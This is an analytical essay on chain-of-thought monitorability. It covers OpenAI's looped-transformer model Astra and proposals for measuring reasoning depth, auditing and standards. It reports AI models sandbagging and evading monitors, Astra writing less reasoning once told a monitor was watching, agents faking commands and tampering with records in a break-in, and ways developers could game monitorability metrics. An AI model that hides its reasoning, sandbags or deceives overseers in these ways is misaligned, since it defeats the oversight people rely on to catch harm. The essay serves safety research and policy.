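This control makes sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) much harder to catch. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read the chain of thought still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a programming benchmark, it caught none of Astra's. Letting the monitor see the model's actions as well helps little, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. The first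 layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught 2.1% of Astra's covert sandbagging on the programming benchmark and almost none on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

Perhaps the most worrying result came from a test in which OpenAI did not tell Astra to hide anything. OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message that such a monitor was watching, Astra wrote far less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Astra carried out some successful attacks without writing any reasoning.

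A monitor with access to actions as well as reasoning still caught every one of these attacks. OpenAI also gave Astra secret mathematics problems during its programming work, each requiring between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor with the full record always detected this. OpenAI infers that Astra cannot conceal reasoning it has to write down, so it can evade monitors mainly on tasks it can do without writing. But the range of those tasks has grown. The UK institute's estimate of 30.9 minutes is more than eight times the figure for Sol, and the institute has elsewhere put Astra at about 40 minutes. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. It also ran out of time to test how well monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent.

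### The case for releasing it

OpenAI justified releasing Astra by citing its better behaviour. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and the monitor has less to flag when a model writes less. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the cases where either model showed this awareness left the improvement at about 57%, but this correction works only if a model that suspects it is being tested writes down that suspicion.

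The test with the forbidden target is better evidence, because an attack leaves traces that don't depend on the model's account of itself. Sol attacked the target in more than half of the runs and Astra in none. Outside testers were more cautious. In 41.1% of samples at one setting, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that Astra knew it was being evaluated. Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were therefore not substantial evidence either way. The UK institute placed Astra in simulated hacking contests, where it attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't cover internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade it. Astra is probably better behaved than Sol, but the weaker monitoring makes it harder to know by how much.

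OpenAI also promised not to accept "further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. This is firmer than most of the promises in the previous section because it forbids something. But OpenAI did not name the limit or say who would check it.

### How much the architecture mattered

According to the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and fairly confident that nobody had directly graded that text. Control had risen during reinforcement learning, whereas in March OpenAI had reported that more training of this kind reduced it. Pachocki's essay of 6 September, *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons for the wider decline in monitorability. Models now mix their reasoning with messages that developers have to supervise,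 they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write nothing down. The essay does not discuss Astra's architecture.

OpenAI's denial covers control over the text, but not the jump in what Astra can do without any text, which recurrent depth would most directly improve. The system card notes that the two rose together. In November OpenAI reported that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. One critic roughly guessed that Astra's general ability would have put it at five to nine minutes on the UK institute's mathematics test, far below the 30.9 it reached. Recurrent depth may have contributed to that gap, but so may contamination of the test or some other change in training.

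If OpenAI is right that the architecture mattered little, the problem is worse for the industry as a whole, because a company can decide not to add loops more easily than it can decide not to make its models more intelligent. Every competitor that made its models more intelligent would lose readable reasoning without breaking any agreement.

### A line crossed or a limited step

Most critics worried less about Astra itself than about what might follow it. Several of the experts in Kahn's article feared that OpenAI would normalize the technique, and that other companies would copy and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Greenblatt worried most about the natural next step, a model that reasons almost entirely in its internal numbers, and he hoped OpenAI would go no further. His colleague Buck Shlegeris pointed out that OpenAI would now be able to increase the recurrence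 massively. Alex Mallen, also of Redwood Research, thought that agents working together might start to communicate in latent form because it was more efficient, and that a company would then find it very hard to return to natural language.

Greenblatt used the Hugging Face break-in to explain the danger. The agents had been eager to tamper with the records of their own work, and had faked some of the commands they appeared to run. He argued that if they had been able to plan at length without writing, they could have built an elaborate false account of events without revealing it in their written reasoning.

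Hashim describes a stricter position, that any step that weakens monitorability amounts to "crossing the Rubicon". People who hold this position object to even a small sacrifice because they want a norm that no company ever sacrifices monitorability for performance.

OpenAI's researchers agreed that unmonitorable models would be dangerous but disputed that their company had built one. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading laboratory trained a frontier-scale recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model would be among the darkest of the current AI era, but "this day is not today". He and Jasmine Wang, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper with him, wanted the laboratories to commit jointly to preventing it. Korbak's colleague Micah Carroll said that a race set off by a false belief that OpenAI was using neuralese would be "incredibly stupid", and called for shared limits on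 how far monitorability could fall.

An outside researcher who posts as xuan made the best technical case for calm, arguing that recurrent depth resembles stacking more layers, which developers have done for years without anyone calling it a breach. A flat ban on loops would forbid a shallow looped model but allow a much deeper ordinary model that could hide more reasoning. But extra layers make a model bigger and more expensive to store, which discourages developers from adding too many. Extra loops don't make a model bigger, so a company could increase them faster. A ban on loops would therefore be crude but hard to weaken gradually, while a limit on depth would be fairer but someone would have to measure depth.

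### What followed

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, and wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He proposed turning today's voluntary safety frameworks into widely mandated standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. He thought the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly was that the world will need them to defend itself against other AI, but he warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness.

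*An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published figures the same day showing that its researchers now got 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. Sam Altman called Pachocki's essay important. A competitor could have found evidence that weekend that OpenAI intended to slow down, or that it intended to move fast.

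No leading rival is publicly known to have released a looped frontier model by early December. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had not announced its own use of loops either, and a model that a competitor began designing in September would probably not have been ready. On 5 December draganover still described Astra only as "reportedly" a looped transformer. In the same post, draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. That is prudent if the method is failing, but a laboratory that expects to replace readable reasoning soon also has less reason to preserve it.

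On 9 September, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to warn that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model would be reliable elsewhere. OpenAI continued to build products with Astra, and on 29 September it added an appendix to the card about dots, always-on agents that run on the model.

OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers, if any, over the dispute. Astra offered them a visible improvement. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on a simulated test of computer use at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for Sol. Nobody has published how much of that gain came from recurrent depth. OpenAI did take on one significant expense, because it now monitors all of Astra's tool use, whether customers or its own staff are using the model. Regulators may have had an opportunity to intervene, because, as Constantin points out, developers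 report monitorability in a filing to the EU's AI Office under the EU's code of practice. But there is no public sign that any regulator penalised OpenAI over the model's monitorability.

Korbak, who had been investigating why Astra could control its chain of thought so well, left OpenAI before it published its November study. The study lists him as an author but gives no reason for his departure.

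### How the case fits the theory

In the four-laboratory example, an agreement survives only if its members discover a breach soon enough. In Astra's case, an anonymous source told a reporter, who made the information public two days before the release. OpenAI must have settled on the architecture before it trained the model, so it had probably been using the technique for months. The UK institute and Apollo had tested Astra before its release, but OpenAI published their findings only with the system card. No competitor or regulator is known to have given a warning earlier.

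Leaks are also an unreliable way to enforce an agreement, because they depend on somebody being willing to risk a job. The policy analyst Dean Ball compared the dispute over Astra to arguing on social media about a public company's finances when there should be audited accounts. He wanted independent experts to examine architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public.

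Adler's "redline" did not exist in writing. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and OpenAI could say it had, since it measured the decline, published it and explained why it was releasing the model anyway. It did not explain the change in architecture, although the position paper had suggested doing so for models with less monitorable designs. The Frontier Model Forum's norm against such architectures applied only if all else was equal, and the source said that recurrent depth had made Astra better. OpenAI therefore broke an expectation that many researchers held, but it broke hardly any written rules. The expectation still had some force, since public anger led OpenAI's chief scientist to disclose a figure for Astra's depth within an afternoon, which none of the written promises required.

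If the laboratories are in the assurance game described earlier, a mistaken belief about OpenAI could have started a race. In that game, each laboratory keeps its reasoning readable only if it sees at least a 62.5% chance that all three rivals are doing the same. A competitor that was 95% sure of each of the other two would have needed to be about 69% sure of OpenAI. On the evening of 1 September, many researchers were far less confident than that. Pachocki's reply came four hours later, too soon for any company to have redesigned a model, and it probably restored some of their confidence. A false report that went uncorrected for several months would be more dangerous, especially if the accused company had no trusted way to disprove it.

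The same report could also have encouraged a race because competitors learned from it, correctly, that recurrent depth had improved a frontier model. No assurance about Astra's depth could undo that disclosure. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI complained during the dispute that disclosing the technical methods behind frontier models speeds up the spread of their capabilities, and said that the bar for doing so should be very high. His objection applies to official disclosure as much as to leaks, because a laboratory that reassures its rivals by explaining exactly how it uses loops may also teach them to use loops.

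## How a breach could be detected

Competitors first heard about Astra's design because somebody talked to a reporter. For a more dependable warning, they would need to know how much reasoning a rival's model can do without writing it down, how readily it leaves things out of what it writes, and whether a monitor can still use the text that remains. Researchers have a test for each of these, but a developer can improve most of the scores without making its models easier to monitor.

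### Counting the steps between readable words

The simplest measure of unwritten reasoning would be the number of layers, but engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a stricter count in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, each combining at most two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through this circuit that doesn't pass through a readable point, such as a written token. In principle, the count should use the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that does the same job as the model. Researchers usually can't find that circuit, so they measure the depth of one they can find, which gives an upper limit.

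Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps) and applies the function (one step), which makes four steps in all. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Running the second layer four times in a loop would make the depth 2 + (4 × 4) + 3 = 21.

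For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula. If the model has L layers, represents each token by d numbers and reads a text of S tokens, its depth is roughly:

L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up. Suppose an ordinary model has 60 layers, uses 4,096 numbers for each token and reads about a million tokens. The logarithms are 12 and 20, so each layer adds 48 + 20 + 17 = 85 steps, and the depth is 5,100. Running all the layers twice would give a depth of 10,200, and running them four times would give 20,400. Doubling the width of the ordinary model would add only 240 steps. A model that fed its internal numbers back into itself 1,000 times before writing anything would have a depth of 5.1 million.

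Measuring depth is therefore a good way to detect the kind of redesign that critics of Astra feared would come next. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning deeper than 17,000. They estimate that ordinary scaling would double depth only every three or four years, so a company that doubled it in a single release would need to explain the increase.

However, the absolute figure depends heavily on the method. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted 4,490 steps by hand and 5,728 with an automatic tool, while the more permissive rules of Sheffield and colleagues gave 1,954. The highest count is nearly three times the lowest, a bigger difference than running every layer twice would make. Companies with secret architectures should therefore report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's, measuring both with the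 same method and the same effort to find shortcuts. Pachocki's figure for Astra did not meet this standard because OpenAI has never published the architecture of GPT-4.

The count also depends on which points in the circuit qualify as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept a point if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there and nobody has since added symbols that did not come from such material. They also require that the developer not use the text to carry some other kind of data. Otherwise a company could encode a model's internal numbers as passable English, decode them on the next pass, and claim that the model reasoned in words.

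The depth measure excludes the effects of ordinary training by design. A model could learn to write garbled notes, or to do several reasoning steps in one pass, without changing its depth. A developer could therefore accurately report a low depth for a model whose chain of thought was useless to a monitor. The measure can also overstate how much reasoning a model could hide. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 12,200 steps of depth from a repeated calculation that is very unlikely to be able to conceal a plan, because it handles only 16 numbers at a time and uses nothing the model has learned.

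A developer that wanted to mislead outsiders could report its model's depth at a low number of loops and then use more loops for difficult work. Sheffield and colleagues therefore regard the greatest depth used in practice as the most important figure. A developer could also train a shallow model on the output of a deep one. The shallow model might pick up skills it would not have developed on its own, such as hiding messages in ordinary text, without any change in its depth. Sheffield and colleagues would like companies to disclose this kind of training.

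### What a model can leave unwritten

No-CoT capability is closer to what people worry about because it measures what a model can do, not just what its design allows. Better models usually improve both with and without written reasoning, so Redwood Research suggests comparing the two gains. Suppose a company's past models gained one point on a broad ability index without written reasoning for every four points they gained with it. If a new architecture adds four points with written reasoning and five without, the second gain is four points larger than expected, which suggests that reasoning has moved out of the text.

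The result depends on how hard the testers try. A model that has to answer at once may not perform at its best, so a developer that used only a short prompt would get a low, reassuring score. Training the model for the test reveals more of its ability, but Sheffield and colleagues warn that heavy training may also teach it new skills. A developer could even train its model to fail on purpose whenever it can't write out its reasoning, which would lower the score without removing the underlying ability. No-CoT capability, unlike depth, also can't be measured until the model exists, so it can't help a company decide whether to build one.

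CoT controllability tests examine the reasoning text itself. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the paper behind OpenAI's March 2026 results, describes asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason about a genetics problem without mentioning the word "chromosome". The model followed instructions of this kind only 5% of the time. OpenAI calls the test a "canary eval" because a rising score is an early sign that models are learning to shape or hide their reasoning. Astra's score later rose sharply, so the test did give a warning in that case.

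But the test measures whether a model changes its reasoning when a user tells it to, while the danger is a model that does so for its own purposes. The tasks are also public, so a developer could train a model to ignore such instructions without removing its ability to leave things out of its reasoning. An outside tester could make this harder by keeping some instructions secret. OpenAI found that prompts optimised to raise the score on one set of instructions worked poorly on new kinds, such as writing without spaces, so a model trained to fail the public set might well still follow the private instructions and reveal its ability.

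A high controllability score might also indicate how a model was trained. In an online discussion of Chen, McCarthy and colleagues' *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a post about the same research, one of the researchers suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored high because its training put pressure on its chain of thought, and that later Claude models scored lower partly because their training did not. If this hypothesis is right, controllability, unlike depth, could help outsiders detect a company that had broken a rule against supervising the reasoning.

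### Grading the text and testing the monitor

Legibility and coverage are easy to score, because another language model can do it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades both from 0 to 4. In one example, a model must find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A full derivation in English scores 4 on both scales. The same derivation in German, in reply to a question in English, scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. If the model writes only that it must compute the square root of 25, it scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because a reader cannot tell where the 25 came from.

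The graders look only at correct answers to hard problems, where the model probably needed its written reasoning. But a model that admits to guessing the answer to a multiple-choice question gets full marks for coverage, so one that worked out the answer silently could claim to have guessed. A developer could also raise the scores without making the text more informative by using them as rewards in training, which Emmons and colleagues advise against. The five models they tested in 2025 all scored above 95% on both scales, which leaves little room to distinguish a good model from a slightly better one. The scores are more likely to reveal a sharp decline than a gradual one.

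Testers use stress tests to assess whether a monitor would catch a model that was trying to avoid detection, which none of these measurements shows. They give the model an ordinary task and a forbidden one, encourage it to do both unnoticed, and record how often the monitor catches it. Redwood Research recommends several levels of encouragement, from a brief instruction to training the model to avoid detection, because a model may hide an ability from testers who don't try hard to find it.

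A developer can easily conceal how hard its testers tried. It can also tune its monitor to the tests, which raises the catch rate on those tests but perhaps not elsewhere. Redwood Research proposes that testers also study misbehaviour from ordinary use and look for the largest steps of reasoning that the model did not write down. A developer would find it harder to prepare for these cases, but outsiders can study them only if the developer shares them.

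### Reports on every near-frontier model

In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed regular reports of these measurements. The reports would cover any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that no customer will use.

A company would publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across these models, including the deepest in significant use and those its own staff use most. It would also disclose whether its agents exchange internal numbers or store shared memories in that form, because some ways of doing this add little depth and might not show up in the published range. An outside evaluator would confirm the report. It could do this without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims.

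The company would also publish its evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability, and show outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would check that the company had described its experiments accurately, run some of their own, and publish a report with trade secrets removed. Reviews would happen about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increased depth, which would help rivals discover a breach sooner. Under this scheme, Astra's depth would have been reportable as soon as a version of the model was capable enough, which must have been some time before its release.

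The last part is a policy document in which a company would say which designs it considers a threat to monitorability, what evidence would convince it that such a design was safe, and how it would weigh performance against readability. Redwood Research would also like to know roughly what share of research computing and how many researchers a company devotes to these designs. A policy like this would be less vague than earlier promises, because outsiders could compare a company's models with its own rule. But the company would still write the rule, and could choose one that allowed everything it already planned to do. The figures on computing and staff might be more useful to a worried competitor, since they could reveal a change of direction before anyone had trained a model.

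### Five conditions and an audit

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman, proposes adding a few standard items to the system cards that companies already publish. It matches each of its five conditions to something a developer could report. The July 2026 version asked for four indicators in addition to outside access to the reasoning text. The November version also counts access as an indicator and expands it to include details of the architecture, because a looped model can keep writing reasoning text while depending on that text less.

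| Condition | What the developer would disclose | How fully all three developers disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its reasoning and needs to do so for complex work | The raw text and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders | Partly |
| People can read the text | Average legibility, from 0 to 4 | Partly |
| The text reflects the computation behind the answer | Results of several tests, each for a different kind of unfaithfulness | Partly |
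| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past it | Partly |
| The text adds something to watching actions | Results for monitors that see the actions, the text or both | Fully |

The right-hand column shows the results of an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, based on public documents up to mid-October 2026. All three received the same marks. Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each item. This seems a little generous, since only the last item received full marks. A partial mark often meant that a company had tested only one kind of task, or had published its results in a research paper rather than a system card.

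One number would not be enough to measure faithfulness, because a model can pass any one of the following tests and fail the others. To find justifications that a model invented after settling on an answer, testers plant a hint and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. To find text that the model needs for its computation but that doesn't describe the computation, they alter the text and see how the answer changes. To find hidden messages, they reword the text and check whether the model gets worse at the task.

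Davies and Bearman let developers choose the tests, partly so that nobody can train a model to pass a fixed set. They also complain that today's scores are hard to compare because every company uses its own methods, but their scheme would do little to change that. A laboratory needs comparable scores to tell whether a rival has kept to an agreement, so the agreement would probably have to name some of the tests and let an evaluator keep the questions private.

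Davies and Bearman's indicators also measure how monitorable a model is, but mostly leave out the causes, such as how much pressure training put on the text, because these are commercially sensitive and often impossible for outsiders to verify. A falling score could therefore come from a deliberate breach or from a more intelligent model. Redwood Research's depth reports would help to distinguish the two, since a company adds loops by choice. But the reports would miss a company that kept its architecture unchanged and trained the useful content out of the text.

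### Secrets, hidden text and unreleased models

Nobody outside a company can repeat its tests without the raw reasoning, which several developers hide from their customers. If developers released it, competitors could train on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies.

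Laboratories have shared raw chains of thought with an outside evaluator at least once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally, and Davies and Bearman note that participants shared raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Information about model architecture is more sensitive. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share this information with evaluators when it was highly relevant, but that the risk of an accidental leak was high.

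An evaluator that gets access may not be able to share what it learns. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could still tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

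This arrangement might work better than it sounds for keeping reasoning readable, because rivals mainly need to know whether a laboratory has complied. A statement such as "no model in use is more than twice as deep as this public one" would tell them that without revealing the models' designs. Scientists would need much more information to judge whether twice the depth was dangerous.

Breaches involving models that a company keeps to itself may be detected late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, and described the position on 15 July. METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November. In the later one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the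 July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public therefore learned of this possibility almost four months after 15 July, and companies racing to build deeper models could make a lot of progress in that time.

### What an outside reviewer can establish

METR's October review is the best recent example of an outsider assessing a company's own evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were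 not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reviewers also had private access to examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

However, this was a fairly light review of a document that Anthropic had written. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal report alone. They could judge whether its argument followed from the facts it gave, but they could not look for evidence it omitted. A reviewer who checked a depth report in the same way could find an arithmetic mistake but never learn about a looped prototype that the company had not listed.

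Preparing material for an outside organisation sometimes leads a company to find evidence that its own search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Nobody seems to have hidden anything, so a company's first report may be incomplete even when it is honest.

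Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. In May, METR (2026) had written that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, so an evaluator can disagree publicly and still be invited back. But a company that disliked the criticism could choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

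Newer terms address part of this. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This arrangement would work well for checking architecture, because people who work alongside the engineers are more likely to hear about an unreported prototype. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, as it did in November, and could presumably end the arrangement.

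All of these checks require the company's cooperation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI systems in use, including chain-of-thought monitorability. Most already have some commercial technology behind them, but they are ready only if the organisation running the AI cooperates. None was adequate against a highly capable state. Outside review can therefore reassure rivals who have agreed to it, but it offers little protection against developers outside the agreement.

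### Staff who can speak freely

Interviewing employees to check for a breach costs little and reveals few secrets, but it works only if they can answer frankly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had helped write the July 2025 position paper.

The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that the researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared communications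 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish people who mishandle its secrets. But an evaluator who relies on interviews needs employees to volunteer things their managers might prefer to keep quiet, and after October some employees may wonder which answers could get them fired. This could weaken a depth report even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, because the evaluator could no longer treat employees' silence as reassuring.

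A company could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before any interview, which topics staff may discuss with the evaluator without asking permission. One obvious topic is the number of times a model runs its layers. The evaluator could also choose whom to interview and compare their answers, so that a false report would require several people to lie. Redwood Research's whistleblowing channel would matter most for prototypes, which only a small team might know about.

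### Whether auditing comes too early

Cotra thinks that discussion of verification and auditing is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. If a model does well on an alignment benchmark, its training may have taught it only to do well on that benchmark. An auditor who certified a company on this basis would lend authority to a result that nobody knows how to interpret.

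She first wants fuller published evidence, which would bring in scientists who stand to lose from a catastrophe but have little to gain from faster progress, and who might weigh safety against speed differently. It would also let people judge the evaluators. When an evaluator publishes only a verdict, it is hard to tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. METR's heavily redacted November assessment shows how far current practice can fall short, even when the evaluator wants to publish more.

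Her objection is strong against a claim such as "our model's reasoning is monitorable enough", but much weaker against "our model runs its layers only once". Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure to be worked out before training begins, from the architecture, training recipe and planned settings, without predicting how the model will behave. They admit that unfamiliar designs will need some human judgement. But an evaluator could already find out whether a company's models use loops, how many, and whether its agents send one another anything except text.

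A laboratory trying to decide whether its competitors have abandoned readable reasoning can use these simple facts long before the science is settled. On 1 September 2026, an evaluator who already knew Astra's depth could have confirmed or corrected Pachocki's figure the same day. These facts would not show how much depth is safe, which would require the kind of evidence Cotra wants, so a limit that rivals chose now might turn out to be too strict or too loose.

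## Standards bodies, industry forums and competition law

Rival laboratories could learn a lot from simple facts about one another's models, such as how many times a model runs its layers, but only if they all count the same way. A standard could define how to count. It could also list designs that developers should avoid, but competitors who agreed among themselves to avoid those designs might be breaking competition law.

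### What a standard adds to a promise

When Pachocki said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, he didn't say what he was counting. A standard would give every company the same definition of depth and a test method precise enough that two competent teams measuring the same model would get nearly the same answer. A developer could then pay a certification body (a firm that checks products against standards) to test its model, and display a mark of conformity if the model passed.

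Other organizations can also cite a standard in their own documents. A hospital could require a certificate in one line of a contract, without defining monitorability. An insurer could charge less to cover a certified agent, and a legislature could refer to the standard in a statute.

Citations like these could create a penalty that falls only on the defector, which the four-laboratory example lacked. A laboratory would lose by defecting if buyers who insisted on the mark took away more than the 3 units a period it gains. Each buyer would decide separately, so the laboratories would not have to agree on anything. But the buyers would have to care, and OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers over Astra.

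### From proposal to published text

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Countries vote through their national standards bodies, with one vote each. Companies do not vote, but they send engineers to the national bodies, which nominate some of them to the groups that write the drafts.

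A proposal for an ISO standard first goes to a ballot, which usually lasts twelve weeks. To pass, it needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and at least four or five of them must promise to supply experts. A working group then writes drafts, and the committee comments on them until it reaches broad agreement. Countries have another twelve weeks to vote on the near-final text. It passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. After corrections, and sometimes one more vote, ISO publishes the standard. ISO estimates that the process usually takes about three years.

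A standard proposed when the position paper appeared in July 2025 would have been due around July 2028. OpenAI released Astra less than fourteen months after the paper. A laboratory that released a major model every four months would release nine while the committee worked, and the last might have little in common with the models the first draft described.

ISO has quicker routes than its usual process. It can publish a specification that needs less agreement than a full standard but lapses after a few years unless members turn it into one. The parent committee, JTC 1, can also put a finished text from an approved outside organisation straight to a vote. An industry group could therefore write a test method in a few months, start using it, and seek international approval later. A small group could keep the parts that go out of date fastest, such as the test questions, in a separate list and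 update it twice a year.

### The bodies that might write one

The Frontier Model Forum is the quickest of the likely candidates, and the only one with a clear position on readable reasoning. In January 2026 it asked for standard tests of the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of a model's chain of thought, with a concrete score that developers would report in model cards "as appropriate". It described what should happen "once standard evaluations exist", so there were none at the time. That autumn, developers were still reporting results from their own methods.

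The Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any start-up or smaller company. If the Forum set a standard, its members would therefore be writing rules for themselves and for companies that had not agreed to them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary guidance. CAISI tests models, including some that developers submit voluntarily, but does not regulate the companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explained in June 2026 that a draft federal bill would have made large developers report accidents to CAISI. Its role and technical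 staff would make CAISI a natural place to maintain a test method, though a method that one government controls might not appeal to foreign developers.

SC 42 has a wider membership than the Forum and, unlike the Forum, includes China. In a 2026 report on the effects of AI standards, NIST treats the committee's output as a useful glimpse of existing standards. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and a company can be certified to it without anyone testing a model's reasoning. ISO published it in December 2023, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

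CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. If the European Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to have met the matching legal requirement. But the Commission's request concerns high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the EU handles the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents mainly through a code of practice. The committee also missed its original deadline of April 2025.

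It is uncertain whether CAISI, SC 42 or JTC 21 has begun any project on readable reasoning. Existing work on human oversight or record-keeping could touch on the subject without using the term.

### What a monitorability standard would have to specify

A company could comply with a vague standard as easily as with a vague promise, so a usable standard would need an answer to every question in this table. The answers shown here are invented.

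| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal ones |
| How does a developer state depth? | As a multiple of a named public model's, at the highest number of loops in use |
| Which tests does it require? | A public set, and a private set that the evaluator keeps |
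| Who reads the results? | One named monitor, with the same instructions every time |
| How many runs does each test need? | 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless |
| Who does the testing? | An accredited evaluator with access to the raw reasoning |
| When does testing happen? | Before a company's own staff use the model, and after any major retraining |
| What does the public see? | The depth multiple and every score, but not the architecture |

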